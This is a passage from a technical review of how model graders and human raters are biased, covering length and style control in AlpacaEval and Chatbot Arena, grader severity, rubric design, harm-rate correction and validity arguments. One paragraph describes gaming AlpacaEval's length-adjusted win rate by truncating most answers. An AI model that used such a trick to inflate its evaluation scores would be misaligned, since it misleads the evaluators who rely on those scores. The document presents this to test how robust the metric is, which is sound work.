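| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Adjusted | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Adjusted | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Raw | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
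| Mixtral 8x7B | Adjusted | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |

Claude 2.1's detailed version still scored 12 points higher than its concise version. The adjustment may have missed part of the grader's bias toward longer answers, or the detailed answers may have been more helpful.

The adjustment also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for an improvement was inconclusive ($p = 0.07$). The Arena ranking used in this comparison dated from before Arena's operators introduced style control, and they later found that voters also favoured longer answers. The higher correlation may therefore mean only that the adjustment brought GPT-4 Turbo's preference for length closer to that of the voters. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that internet users may focus on surface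 features.

Adjusted scores can also be gamed. In one attack, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The few intact answers did well and the short ones did badly, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a high win rate at equal length. The adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large length coefficients reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

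Honest models can cause a milder form of the same problem. If a model's answers are nearly always shorter than the baseline's, its estimated win rate at equal length is an extrapolation from very few cases.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, applied a similar method to the public's votes. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) describes a regression with four style features: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. For each feature, LMSYS divided the difference between the two responses' values by the sum of those values. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.02 between responses of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between responses of 20 and 40. LMSYS then normalised these quotients to compare the coefficients.

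| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalised differences have a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, a response that is one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one would win about 56% of the time. If it instead had one standard deviation more lists, it would win about 51% of the time.

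The coefficient for lists was more than three times as large when LMSYS left length out of the regression. Longer answers probably contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then included some of the effect of length. Any feature missing from the regression can distort the coefficients of the others in this way, including features that nobody has measured.

Style control moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that these results are observational, so style may be confounded with quality. For example, showing the reasoning for a hard question can make an answer both longer and better. The group hoped to run randomised trials to measure the effects of style directly.

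Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. The same limitation applies, since a positive tone may be more common in better answers.

Chatbot Arena, now a company called Arena, still uses style control. According to its *FAQ*, it adds style features to a Bradley–Terry regression, as it did in 2024. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, so readers can see how much a model's rank depends on the adjustment. LMArena has published the code as *Arena-Rank*, and LMArena (2025) released 140,000 conversations with the style counts that the code needs. Anyone who disagrees with the choice of features can therefore rerun the analysis with different ones.

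The *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 Arena made the ranking without style adjustment the default for search, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from comparisons it had inserted into ordinary conversations, and found two new biases in them. Voters favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias. The correction for position is easy to justify. The case for correcting for company is less clear, because a model that follows on naturally from the earlier replies may really be more helpful to the user.

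### The choice of controls can decide the ranking

Scale AI, a data company, runs a rival leaderboard that also controls for how long each response takes to load. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), responses won 20% of comparisons when they were 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative and 67% when they were 2,000 tokens longer. Users also tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may see a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that some unmeasured difference could explain the pattern.

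The report gives each model's rank under each control separately:

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, extended thinking | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

A single adjusted ranking would hide the choice of whether to adjust for length and formatting. Gemini 2.5 Pro is first or fourth depending on whether length counts as part of helpfulness. Controlling for formatting moved o3 up four places, because its raw output often lacked formatting. Removing that disadvantage makes sense for a company that will format the text itself, but not for one that will show customers the raw output.

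### Estimating the behaviour of graders

When several graders score the same responses, a regression can include terms for the graders as well as for the responses. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, present a general framework for this from the UK AI Security Institute. Their basic regression for scores has the form

$$\text{underlying score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{grader} + \beta_2\,\text{model} + \beta_3\,(\text{grader} \times \text{model})$$

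The underlying score is continuous, and the regression also estimates the cut-points that divide it into grades from 1 to 10. The step from 3 to 4 therefore doesn't have to be as large as the step from 9 to 10. An evaluator who suspects a length bias can add length as another term.

The terms for grader and for grader × model have very different consequences. Suppose a person and a model grader give two models these average scores:

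| Grader | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Model grader | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The model grader is stricter by 1 point on average. The grader term captures this severity, which lowers both models' scores equally and so doesn't change which one wins. But the model grader also scores A 1 point above the other model, while the person scores them equally. The grader × model term captures this difference, which affects the comparison. If A and the grader come from the same family, the difference could be self-preference. It could also come from a fault in the person's scores, since the regression measures only how the two graders differ, not which one is right.

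The framework is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect. An evaluator can decide in advance how large an effect can be and still be harmless, and treat two graders as equivalent only if every value in the range is within that limit. This is better than inferring equivalence from a statistically insignificant difference, which might only mean that the sample was small.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data. In the first example, a person and a model grader score the same 100 responses, and the regression shows that the model grader is stricter. The examples show how to run the analysis but aren't evidence about any real grader's biases.

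### Three methods from educational measurement

Examination boards have long used related methods for human graders. A generalizability study estimates how much variance comes from each source, then predicts how reliable other grading designs would be. Let $\sigma^2_p$ be the variance due to the responses, $\sigma^2_g$ the variance due to graders' severity, $\sigma^2_{pg}$ the variance due to graders' individual reactions to particular responses, and $\sigma^2_e$ the variance between repeat gradings. With $n_g$ graders who each score every response $n_r$ times, the reliability of the score is

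$$\frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \dfrac{\sigma^2_g + \sigma^2_{pg}}{n_g} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_g n_r}}$$

An evaluator who needs only the order of the responses can leave out $\sigma^2_g$, since severity doesn't affect it. The first section gave these variances for Brazilian essays as 14,552, 4,048, 3,471 and 1,877. They imply roughly the following:

| Design | Reliability of the order | Reliability of the score itself |
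|---|---|---|
| One grader, one grading | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| One grader, three gradings | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Three graders, one grading each | 0.89 | 0.82 |

The last two designs cost about the same if the graders have similar prices, but using different graders helps much more than asking the same grader again.

The many-facet Rasch model goes further and estimates each grader's severity, so that an evaluator can correct for it. For response $p$, criterion $i$ and grader $j$, the log-odds of getting grade $k$ and not the one below it are

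$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_p - b_i - c_j - \tau_k$$

where $\theta_p$ is the quality of the response, $b_i$ the difficulty of the criterion, $c_j$ the grader's severity and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of reaching grade $k$. This is particularly useful when different graders score different responses. If two graders have some responses in common, the evaluator can estimate from those which grader is stricter, and then compare the rest fairly. Without any overlap, direct or through other graders, a low average could come from a strict grader or from a bad batch.

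Item response theory is a broader family of models that includes the Rasch model. Many of its models also allow graders to differ in discrimination, meaning how strongly their verdicts depend on quality. For a grader that gives pass or fail verdicts,

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_p - c_j)\big)$$

If the discrimination $a_j$ is near zero, the grader passes good and bad responses equally often. A grader with a high $a_j$ passes nearly everything above its threshold $c_j$ and fails nearly everything below it.

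These models estimate the "quality" $\theta_p$ only from what the graders' verdicts have in common, so if most graders reward polished prose, $\theta_p$ will include polish. A better grader that ignored polish would then seem to have low discrimination, because its verdicts would agree less with the others. To find out whether $\theta_p$ measures the construct, the evaluator needs outside evidence, such as paired edits that people have checked.

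### Twelve graders and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 audit of essay grading, shows how much severity can vary. It covers 977 essays from the Brazilian examination and 1,400 student essays in English. Twelve model graders from four providers each scored every essay at least three times, except for one grader that became unavailable before the English part.

On the Brazilian scale from 0 to 1,000, the average scores of the strictest and most lenient graders differed by 219 points. Severity accounted for 16.7% of the total variance, more than any other source except the essays. On the English essays, the strictest and most lenient of the 11 model graders differed by 15–33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%. That comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the extremes of 11 graders tend to be further apart than two graders are. With a measure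 of spread that allows for this, the model graders' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained people's.

Despite these differences, all 12 graders had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56. Subtracting 200 points from every essay's score wouldn't change the correlation, so an evaluator who chose a grader by correlation would miss the difference in severity. That difference would affect how many students passed if a school used the scores with a fixed pass mark.

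The remedy takes fairly little work. The evaluator has the grader score 30 to 100 "anchor" essays that already have trusted human scores, then uses the differences between the two sets of scores to correct the grader's other scores. In the worst case in the audit, this reduced the share of false fails from 56% to 10%. It didn't remove graders' disagreements about particular essays, which a general correction can't fix.

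The audit also compared five pairs of older and newer model versions, and severity shifted in all five, by up to 133 points. A school that switched versions between two year groups could have mistaken such a shift for a sharp decline in students' writing. Correcting the scores with anchor essays reduced this false decline from 133 points to 0.1. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest would have required about 100 essays. The same precaution applies when a developer compares the harmlessness scores of this year's model with last year's.

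The audit's human scores for the Brazilian essays came from websites that mark practice essays, and the number of people who marked each essay is unknown. This makes any grader's distance from a proper human standard uncertain, although the 219-point range doesn't depend on the human scores. Rewording the rubric barely changed the order of the graders by severity in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed it much more in English (0.56). An evaluator who rewrites a rubric should therefore repeat the correction.

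The audit also examined the halo effect, in which a grader's overall impression of an essay influences the scores it gets for separate skills. The first comparison suggested that the effect was at least as strong in model graders as in trained people. A second check, which compared people and models on the same scoring scheme, found no credible evidence that the effect was stronger in models.

### Reliability figures that describe the test set

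Some statistics seem to measure a grader but depend mostly on the responses it scored. Zhu found this problem in the KR-20 coefficient, discussed in the first section, and in two other statistics. Those two apply when a response needs a minimum score to pass. Because they range from 0 to 1, they are easy to read as the probability of a correct decision.

Since Zhu knew the correct verdict on every checklist item, it was possible to calculate what an error-free grader would get:

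| Pass mark, out of 10 | Correct decisions by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Its dependability index | Index for an error-free grader | Its Livingston–Lewis accuracy | Accuracy for an error-free grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.1% | 0.741 | 0.676 | 0.882 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 92.8% | 0.600 | 0.543 | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 90.0% | 0.516 | 0.541 | 0.759 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 91.7% | 0.608 | 0.673 | 0.750 | 0.769 |

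At pass marks of 4 and 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher on both the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy than a grader that never makes a mistake. The dependability index is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, so it depends heavily on how far the responses lie from that mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the ten checklist items as a sample from a larger set and estimates how often the decision would match one based on the whole set. This is a reasonable way to assess the checklist, but it doesn't measure the grader's errors.

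Reliability estimates from item response models can be misleading in a similar way. Zhu criticises Choi and colleagues for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a grader. This reliability is the variance in quality divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. If the error variance is 0.5, a grader has a reliability of 0.80 on a varied set of responses with a quality variance of 2, but 0.62 on a more uniform set with a quality variance of 0.8, so it would pass the test only on the varied set.

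Zhu recommends that evaluators who have some correct labels also calculate any such coefficient on those labels, to see what a perfect grader would get. Zhu also recommends reporting, for each line of the checklist, how often the grader accepts what it should reject and rejects what it should accept. In Zhu's data, five of the 130 lines produced 25 of the 85 errors, so these rates would show an evaluator which lines to rewrite first.

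### Correcting a harm rate for grader error

An evaluator can also use a grader's two error rates to correct the share of responses that it labels harmful. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it leaves unflagged. If the true harm rate is $h$, the flagged share $f$ combines correct flags and false alarms:

$$f = h \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - h)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

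Solving for $h$ gives

$$h = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 8% of a model's responses as harmful. The true rate of harmful responses is $(0.08 + 0.97 - 1)/(0.80 + 0.97 - 1) = 0.05/0.77$, or 6.5%. Out of 1,000 responses, 65 are harmful, and the grader flags 52 of them. It also flags 28 of the 935 safe ones, for a total of 80.

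Suppose the grader also flags 8% of a second model's responses, but this model apologises so often that the grader catches only 60% of its harmful responses. Its true rate is $0.05/0.57$, or 8.8%. The two models look equally safe before the correction, and also after it if the evaluator uses the first model's error rates for both. The evaluator needs separate error rates for each model to see that the second produces harmful responses more often.

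Using the wrong error rates can be worse than making no correction at all. In the earlier example with the HarmBench classifier, a plain writer and a storyteller both gave harmful responses 20% of the time, and the classifier flagged 35.2% and 24.0% of their responses. Correcting with the error rates for plain text gives the right answer for the plain writer:

$$\frac{0.352 + 0.78 - 1}{0.88 + 0.78 - 1} = 20\%$$

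For the storyteller, the same error rates give $(0.24 + 0.78 - 1)/0.66$, or 3%. The correction turns an overestimate of 4 percentage points into an underestimate of 17.

Error rates also have to be estimated precisely, especially the specificity when harm is rare. If the evaluator estimated the specificity of 0.97 from only 100 safe responses, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.92 to 0.99. With the first model's other figures unchanged, the harm rate could then be anywhere from 0% to 8.9%.

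Sensitivity takes a lot of work to estimate for a different reason. People have to read unflagged responses to find the harmful ones that the grader missed, and these are rare. For the first model, 13 of the 920 unflagged responses are harmful. Someone who read 500 of the 920 at random would find about seven, and would then have to do the same for every other model whose style might affect the grader.

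## Changing the rubric, the presentation and the panel of graders

Correcting scores afterwards requires an estimate of the grader's errors, and often a separate one for each model. An evaluator can avoid some of that work by changing the rubric, the text that the grader sees, or who does the grading. A good change makes the grader ignore more irrelevant features without missing more of what matters. The grader's agreement with people can rise even if it does neither of these better, so the evaluator should also retest it with paired edits.

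### Rubrics made of checkable items

An instruction to rate helpfulness from 1 to 10 leaves the grader to decide what helpfulness consists of. The evaluator can instead write yes-or-no items about the content. For a question about a child who has swallowed paracetamol tablets, a rubric might give a point for each of the first three items and subtract one for the fourth:

- The answer advises contacting a poison service or doctor immediately.
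- It says that the amount matters.
- It warns that the child may seem well at first.
- It recommends making the child vomit.

None of these items covers layout or warmth, but length can still affect the total. An answer that lists 20 pieces of advice is more likely than a short one to include the right three, and only items that subtract points can penalise the bad advice among the other 17. Graders also misjudge single items, as Zhu's grader did when it credited claims that the answers did not contain.

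Many rubrics list several criteria but still ask for an overall verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether the verdict follows from the criteria. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. Graders compared each response with one from a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They then considered how much each criterion should count for that question and gave an overall verdict. The researchers predicted the overall verdict $o_i$ from the five criterion scores $f_{ij}$:

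$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores, and used whichever fitted better. The variance of $\epsilon_i$ is the part of the variance in the verdicts that the criteria do not explain.

| Grader | Variance explained by the criteria | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 74% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55% | 45% |
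| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 48% | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 39–40% | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 29% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 10–13% | 87–90% |

Feuer and colleagues interpret the unexplained part as a failure to apply the rubric. Some of it could arise even when graders follow the rubric, because the rubric requires them to weigh the criteria differently for different questions, while the regression uses the same weights throughout. Suppose a grader correctly follows its instructions by grading half the questions entirely on correctness and the other half entirely on style. If the correctness and style scores are independent and vary equally, the regression will explain only 50% of the variance.

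This defence requires the criterion scores to differ, but most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93. If that figure applies to individual responses, changing the weights in the example would leave only about 4% of the variance unexplained. If it applies to the ranking of whole models, the defence still holds. The models in that comparison ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, so similar rankings on correctness and completeness are to be expected.

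In either case, a detailed rubric is weak evidence of what the overall verdict measures. It is safer to ask the grader only for verdicts on the items and add them up with a fixed formula, as Walsh and Ivan's scorer does. The formula makes the weights explicit, and nothing outside the items can enter the total. One favourable impression can still influence every item, though. Grading each item in a separate run makes this less likely, but the scores may not be comparable with earlier ones. When Feuer and colleagues graded criteria separately, the scores changed greatly, while the ranking of models stayed largely the same.

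The wording of a rubric can also introduce irrelevant variance. This rubric included the sentence "Short answers typically score higher on correctness", which makes length part of a criterion about facts. The evaluator should check each item for such sentences before looking for faults in the grader.

### Score labels and reference answers

Even changes that leave a rubric's meaning intact can move scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) had five models score responses from 1 to 5. They then listed the description of the top score first, or replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. In another test, they added a reference answer labelled as worth full marks. The table gives the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, one of their four datasets.

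| Grader | Top score first | Letter grades | Roman numerals | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 18% | 17% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 25% | 29% | 38% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 31% | 25% | 22% | 35% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 31% | 33% | 36% |

The study didn't measure how much scores vary when the same grading is repeated, because the researchers relied on a temperature of zero to keep scores stable. Other graders have changed their verdicts at that setting, so some of the score changes in this study may be random. Most were also small. Listing the top score first changed GPT-4o's scores by an average of 0.29 points.

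Li and colleagues recommend unconventional formats, such as letter grades or scores listed in descending order, but their evidence is thin. Descending order raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.567 to 0.584 on BiGGen Bench, but slightly lowered its correlation with GPT-4.1's scores on two other datasets. The benefits also differed between graders. Keeping one format throughout a comparison is more important, because if the labels change between grading one model version and the next, the effect could look like a change in the models.

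The evidence for including reference answers is stronger. With a full-mark reference and a majority vote over three runs, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.57 to 0.60 on BiGGen Bench and from 0.55 to 0.63 on FLASK, another dataset with human scores. The vote may account for part of this gain, but full-mark references also gave the best or nearly the best accuracy when the researchers compared references with different scores. References worth 1 to 4 points pulled some graders' scores towards the reference's score.

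A reference answer gives the grader facts to check against, so the grader depends less on how sure the response sounds. But the grader may also penalise a good answer for differing from the reference. GPT-4 Turbo showed both effects in Doddapaneni and colleagues' tests. An evaluator can check for unfair penalties by scoring several correct answers that take different approaches.

References suit questions with a known answer but are less useful for harmlessness, where many refusals can be equally safe. For honesty, a reference with the true facts helps the grader judge accuracy, but it doesn't show what the model believed.

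### Nine methods compared

Soumik's comparison of debiasing methods, which appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, shows why agreement with people is a poor test of a remedy. It covers five graders and nine configurations:

1. a plain request for a verdict (the baseline)
2. grading in both orders, with a tie if the verdicts differ
3. a majority vote over three runs of one model
4. a panel of models from different developers
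5. a rubric with five criteria
6. step-by-step reasoning before the verdict
7. a reference answer
8. a low-cost combination of reasoning, the rubric and both orders
9. a fuller combination.

The main results compare the baseline with the two-order method, the rubric, reasoning and the low-cost combination. The agreement figures below come from 400 MT-Bench pairs with human votes. The bias figures come from pairs written to be equal in content. They range from −1 to +1, and positive numbers mean the grader favours formatted or longer responses.

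| Grader | Style bias, baseline | Length bias, baseline | Length bias, combination | Agreement, baseline | Agreement, reasoning | Agreement, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | +0.36 | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | +0.56 | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
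| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.28 | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combination had the highest agreement, 71.0%, at about a tenth of a cent per judgment. Claude Sonnet 4 came close with the same method but cost about 15 times as much. The 95% interval for the best result runs from 67% to 76%, so the order of the top three is uncertain. The combination's gains for Claude and Flash remain statistically significant after correction for the study's 20 comparisons. Claude's gain from reasoning remains significant after correction in one of two analyses. The rubric alone changed agreement by between −1.0 and +2.2 points, none of it statistically significant.

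The combination raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, but it also raised Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.73 and turned its slight preference for shorter answers into a preference for longer ones. Four of the five graders favoured length more under the combination than at baseline. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would have concluded that the combination had debiased Claude. Reasoning reduced style bias more reliably, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but large biases remained.

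Ties explain some of the gains. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, but at baseline every grader except Claude did so in only 3–4% of cases. Grading in both orders produces more ties, because any disagreement between the two verdicts counts as one. Apart from random variation, grading in both orders can't turn a wrong winner into the right one, so it improves agreement only where people also declared a tie.

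On LLMBar, where one response in each pair is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive, grading in both orders lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% because of the extra ties. Reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on the same benchmark from 74.0% to 87.0%. An evaluator should therefore test a method on pairs with a clear winner as well as on close ones, and report ties separately.

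### Removing formatting before grading

Since style was the largest bias, Soumik recommends giving all responses the same formatting before grading, or telling graders to ignore formatting. Soumik doesn't test either remedy.

It does offer some evidence that the preference for formatting is excessive. Two people, one of them Soumik, read 30 of the pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time, whereas four of the five graders chose it 73–97% of the time. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so the choice seems to have been close to a matter of taste.

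The preference also depended on the subject. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude both had the maximum style bias of 1.00. On creative writing, Claude's was zero and GPT-4o favoured plain prose. Removing formatting would therefore affect scores most in mathematics, where it is hardest to call irrelevant because it may help readers follow a calculation. Removing it is easier to justify when grading honesty than when grading helpfulness.

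Conversion to plain text makes two versions that differ only in bold type or bullets look identical to the grader. The grader will therefore pass a paired-edit test of formatting even if the conversion has scrambled a table or turned a list into fragments that read like bad prose. Better checks are to have people confirm that no content is missing and to test whether the grader catches as many planted errors as it did before conversion. Conversion does not remove differences in length, tone or word choice.

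Telling the grader to ignore style takes less work but is less dependable. The graders in Jadhav and colleagues' study received this instruction and still took marks off essays written in a casual style. A grader's explanations won't reliably reveal the problem. Mari Oriyad, Rohban and Soleymani found in *The Silent Judge* that model graders relied on irrelevant cues in the prompt without acknowledging them.

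### Training human raters

Human raters can learn to resist a bias if the training addresses it directly. In *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, Russell and Tao (2004) gave raters the same student compositions in four formats. As in earlier experiments, handwritten versions scored significantly higher than printed ones. Russell and Tao attribute this to errors being easier to see in print, raters expecting more of printed work, and handwriting giving raters a stronger sense of the writer as a person.

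In a second experiment, raters received extra training that explained these causes and had them practise scoring compositions in different formats. The difference between formats disappeared. Ordinary rubric training had not removed such effects in the experiments that Graham and colleagues reviewed, so the explanation or the practice probably removed it here. The study did not test the two separately.

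An evaluator could adapt this for AI responses by having raters score two versions of the same answer, one confident and one hedged, or one with headings and one without, and then discuss any difference in the scores. This teaches raters only about biases the evaluator already knows about. It also can't give raters knowledge they lack, and a reference answer might help more with that.

Training can wear off, or raters can overcorrect and start marking down polished answers. To detect either problem, the evaluator can hide matched versions of the same answer in later batches, far enough apart that raters won't remember the first, and see which version scores higher.

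### Panels and the biases they share

Averaging several graders works well against errors that differ between them. If $k$ graders have equally variable errors and each pair of errors has correlation $r$, the panel is worth

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

independent graders. Five graders with a correlation of 0.6 are worth only about 1.5. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to graders whose outputs are highly correlated. This keeps several near-copies of one model from dominating a panel. But accurate graders also agree with one another because they are right, so it is better to measure the correlation between their *errors*, which requires some trusted labels.

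No weighting can cancel a bias that every grader shares. The average style bias of Soumik's five graders is +0.53, much worse than GPT-4o's +0.10 on its own. A majority vote could do worse than the average suggests, because four of the five strongly favour formatting. Their length biases run in different directions and partly offset each other, but the average is still +0.18. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's panel likewise reduced the apology bias without eliminating it. Choosing models from different developers doesn't ensure that their biases offset each other, so the evaluator has to measure each grader's biases before choosing a panel.

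Voting can even make a shared weakness worse. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* tested 14 model graders that accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. Suppose three graders each catch 25% of wrong outputs and accept 96% of correct ones, with independent errors:

| Rule | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 25% | 4% |
| Majority of three | 16% | 0.5% |
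| Any one of three can reject | 58% | 12% |

A majority vote catches fewer errors than a single grader, while a veto catches more but also raises many false alarms. In the study, a regression that used human labels to correct for each grader's bias estimated model quality more accurately than any of the voting rules.

When false alarms are the main problem, it can help to require a unanimous vote to raise a flag, rather than letting a single vote raise one. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 automated graders that monitor MagicSchool, a set of AI products for schools. The company began raising a flag only when repeated runs all agreed, chose a suitable model for each grader, and softened the rubrics. Confirmed false flags fell by 99%, and the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%.

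Those figures suggest that the new system misses few of the real failures that the old one caught. If 6 of every 1,000 old flags were correct, a 99% cut in the false ones would leave about 10 false flags, and a precision of 49% would then imply about 10 correct ones. This assumes similar samples before and after the change. The new system also caught every case in a test set of egregious failures, but those are the easiest to detect. If each run flags a subtler failure 80% of the time, three independent runs will all flag it only 51% of the time, so a test set for a unanimity rule needs borderline failures too.

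Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing model graders combines several of these methods. Lagonsin's *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (2026), a news report on the guidance, describes three steps. Teams first grade the same output repeatedly and treat large swings in the score as a sign of an ambiguous rubric. They then compare the grader with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance, because a lenient grader can look accurate on a test set of mostly good outputs. Finally, they give each criterion to a separate grader and run at least two models on every output.

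This is sensible advice, but an audit limited to these steps could miss a bias shared by all the graders and the human experts.

The same limit applies to another Google guide, Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, which recommends revising the grader's prompt until its verdicts consistently match human ones. The guide rightly adds a final test on new inputs, because repeated revision can fit the prompt to quirks of the original examples.

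### Matching remedies to problems

| Problem | Remedy | Check that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| The overall verdict departs from the rubric | Grade items separately and add them up with a fixed formula | Error rates for each item are low on answers with known correct verdicts |
| Longer answers collect more credit | Subtract points for wrong or needless content | Padding doesn't raise the score, but adding a useful step does |
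| The grader misses confident errors | Provide a full-mark reference answer | The grader catches more planted errors and still accepts correct answers that differ from the reference |
| Score labels or rubric order affect scores | Keep one format throughout the comparison | Repeat gradings of the same responses differ no more than the noise floor |
| The grader favours formatting that is irrelevant to the construct | Give all responses the same formatting | People find no content missing, and the grader catches as many planted errors as before |
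| Presentation order affects verdicts | Grade both orders | Swapping the order no longer favours either position, and pairs with a clear winner don't become ties |
| Human raters respond to tone or formatting | Train them on that bias, with practice | Hidden matched versions get equal scores in later batches |
| Graders have different biases | Build a panel from graders with measured, offsetting biases | The panel as a whole passes the paired-edit tests |
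| All the graders share a bias | Change the rubric or the text they see, or correct scores with trusted labels | Edits to the biased feature stop changing the panel's verdict, or corrected scores match new trusted labels |
| False alarms swamp real failures | Require repeated runs to agree before raising a flag | The system still flags borderline failures as well as egregious ones |

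## The validity argument a safety evaluation has to make

A grader can pass every paired-edit test and still produce scores that don't support the conclusions people draw from them. Suppose a developer reports that model A scored 81% on an honesty evaluation and model B scored 87%, then concludes that B is more honest and can be released. A better grader would make the two percentages more accurate, but it wouldn't show that the questions resemble the ones users ask or that a score of 87% is high enough for release. To support the conclusion, the developer needs a validity argument, which states each inference between the score and the decision and gives evidence for it.

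### Kane's argument-based validation

The method comes from educational measurement. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the professional standards of the time explained how to collect many kinds of evidence but not which kinds a particular test needed. Kane thought this encouraged test developers to pick the easiest evidence to get and treat it as sufficient.

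Kane's solution is to write two arguments. The interpretive argument sets out the reasoning from the score to the conclusion, including its assumptions. The validity argument then gives reasons to believe the interpretive argument.

Kane's example is an algebra test that a college uses to place students in either calculus or remedial algebra. The college assumes that calculus requires certain algebra skills, that the test measures those skills, and that the pass mark is appropriate. It also assumes, perhaps without stating it, that the remedial course works. If that course teaches nothing, placing students in it doesn't help them, however accurately the test measures algebra. Kane considers hidden assumptions like this one especially troublesome, and recommends collecting evidence on the most doubtful assumptions first.

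Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, divides the chain into four inferences:

- **Scoring** goes from a response to a score.
- **Generalization** goes from the score on these questions to the score that other questions of the same kind, other graders and other occasions would give.
- **Extrapolation** goes from behaviour in the test to behaviour outside it.
- **Decision** goes from that behaviour to an action, such as releasing a model.

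The second term, "generalization," can confuse people who work on AI. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that in machine learning it usually refers to a property of the model. In a validity argument, it refers to a property of the result and is closer to reproducibility.

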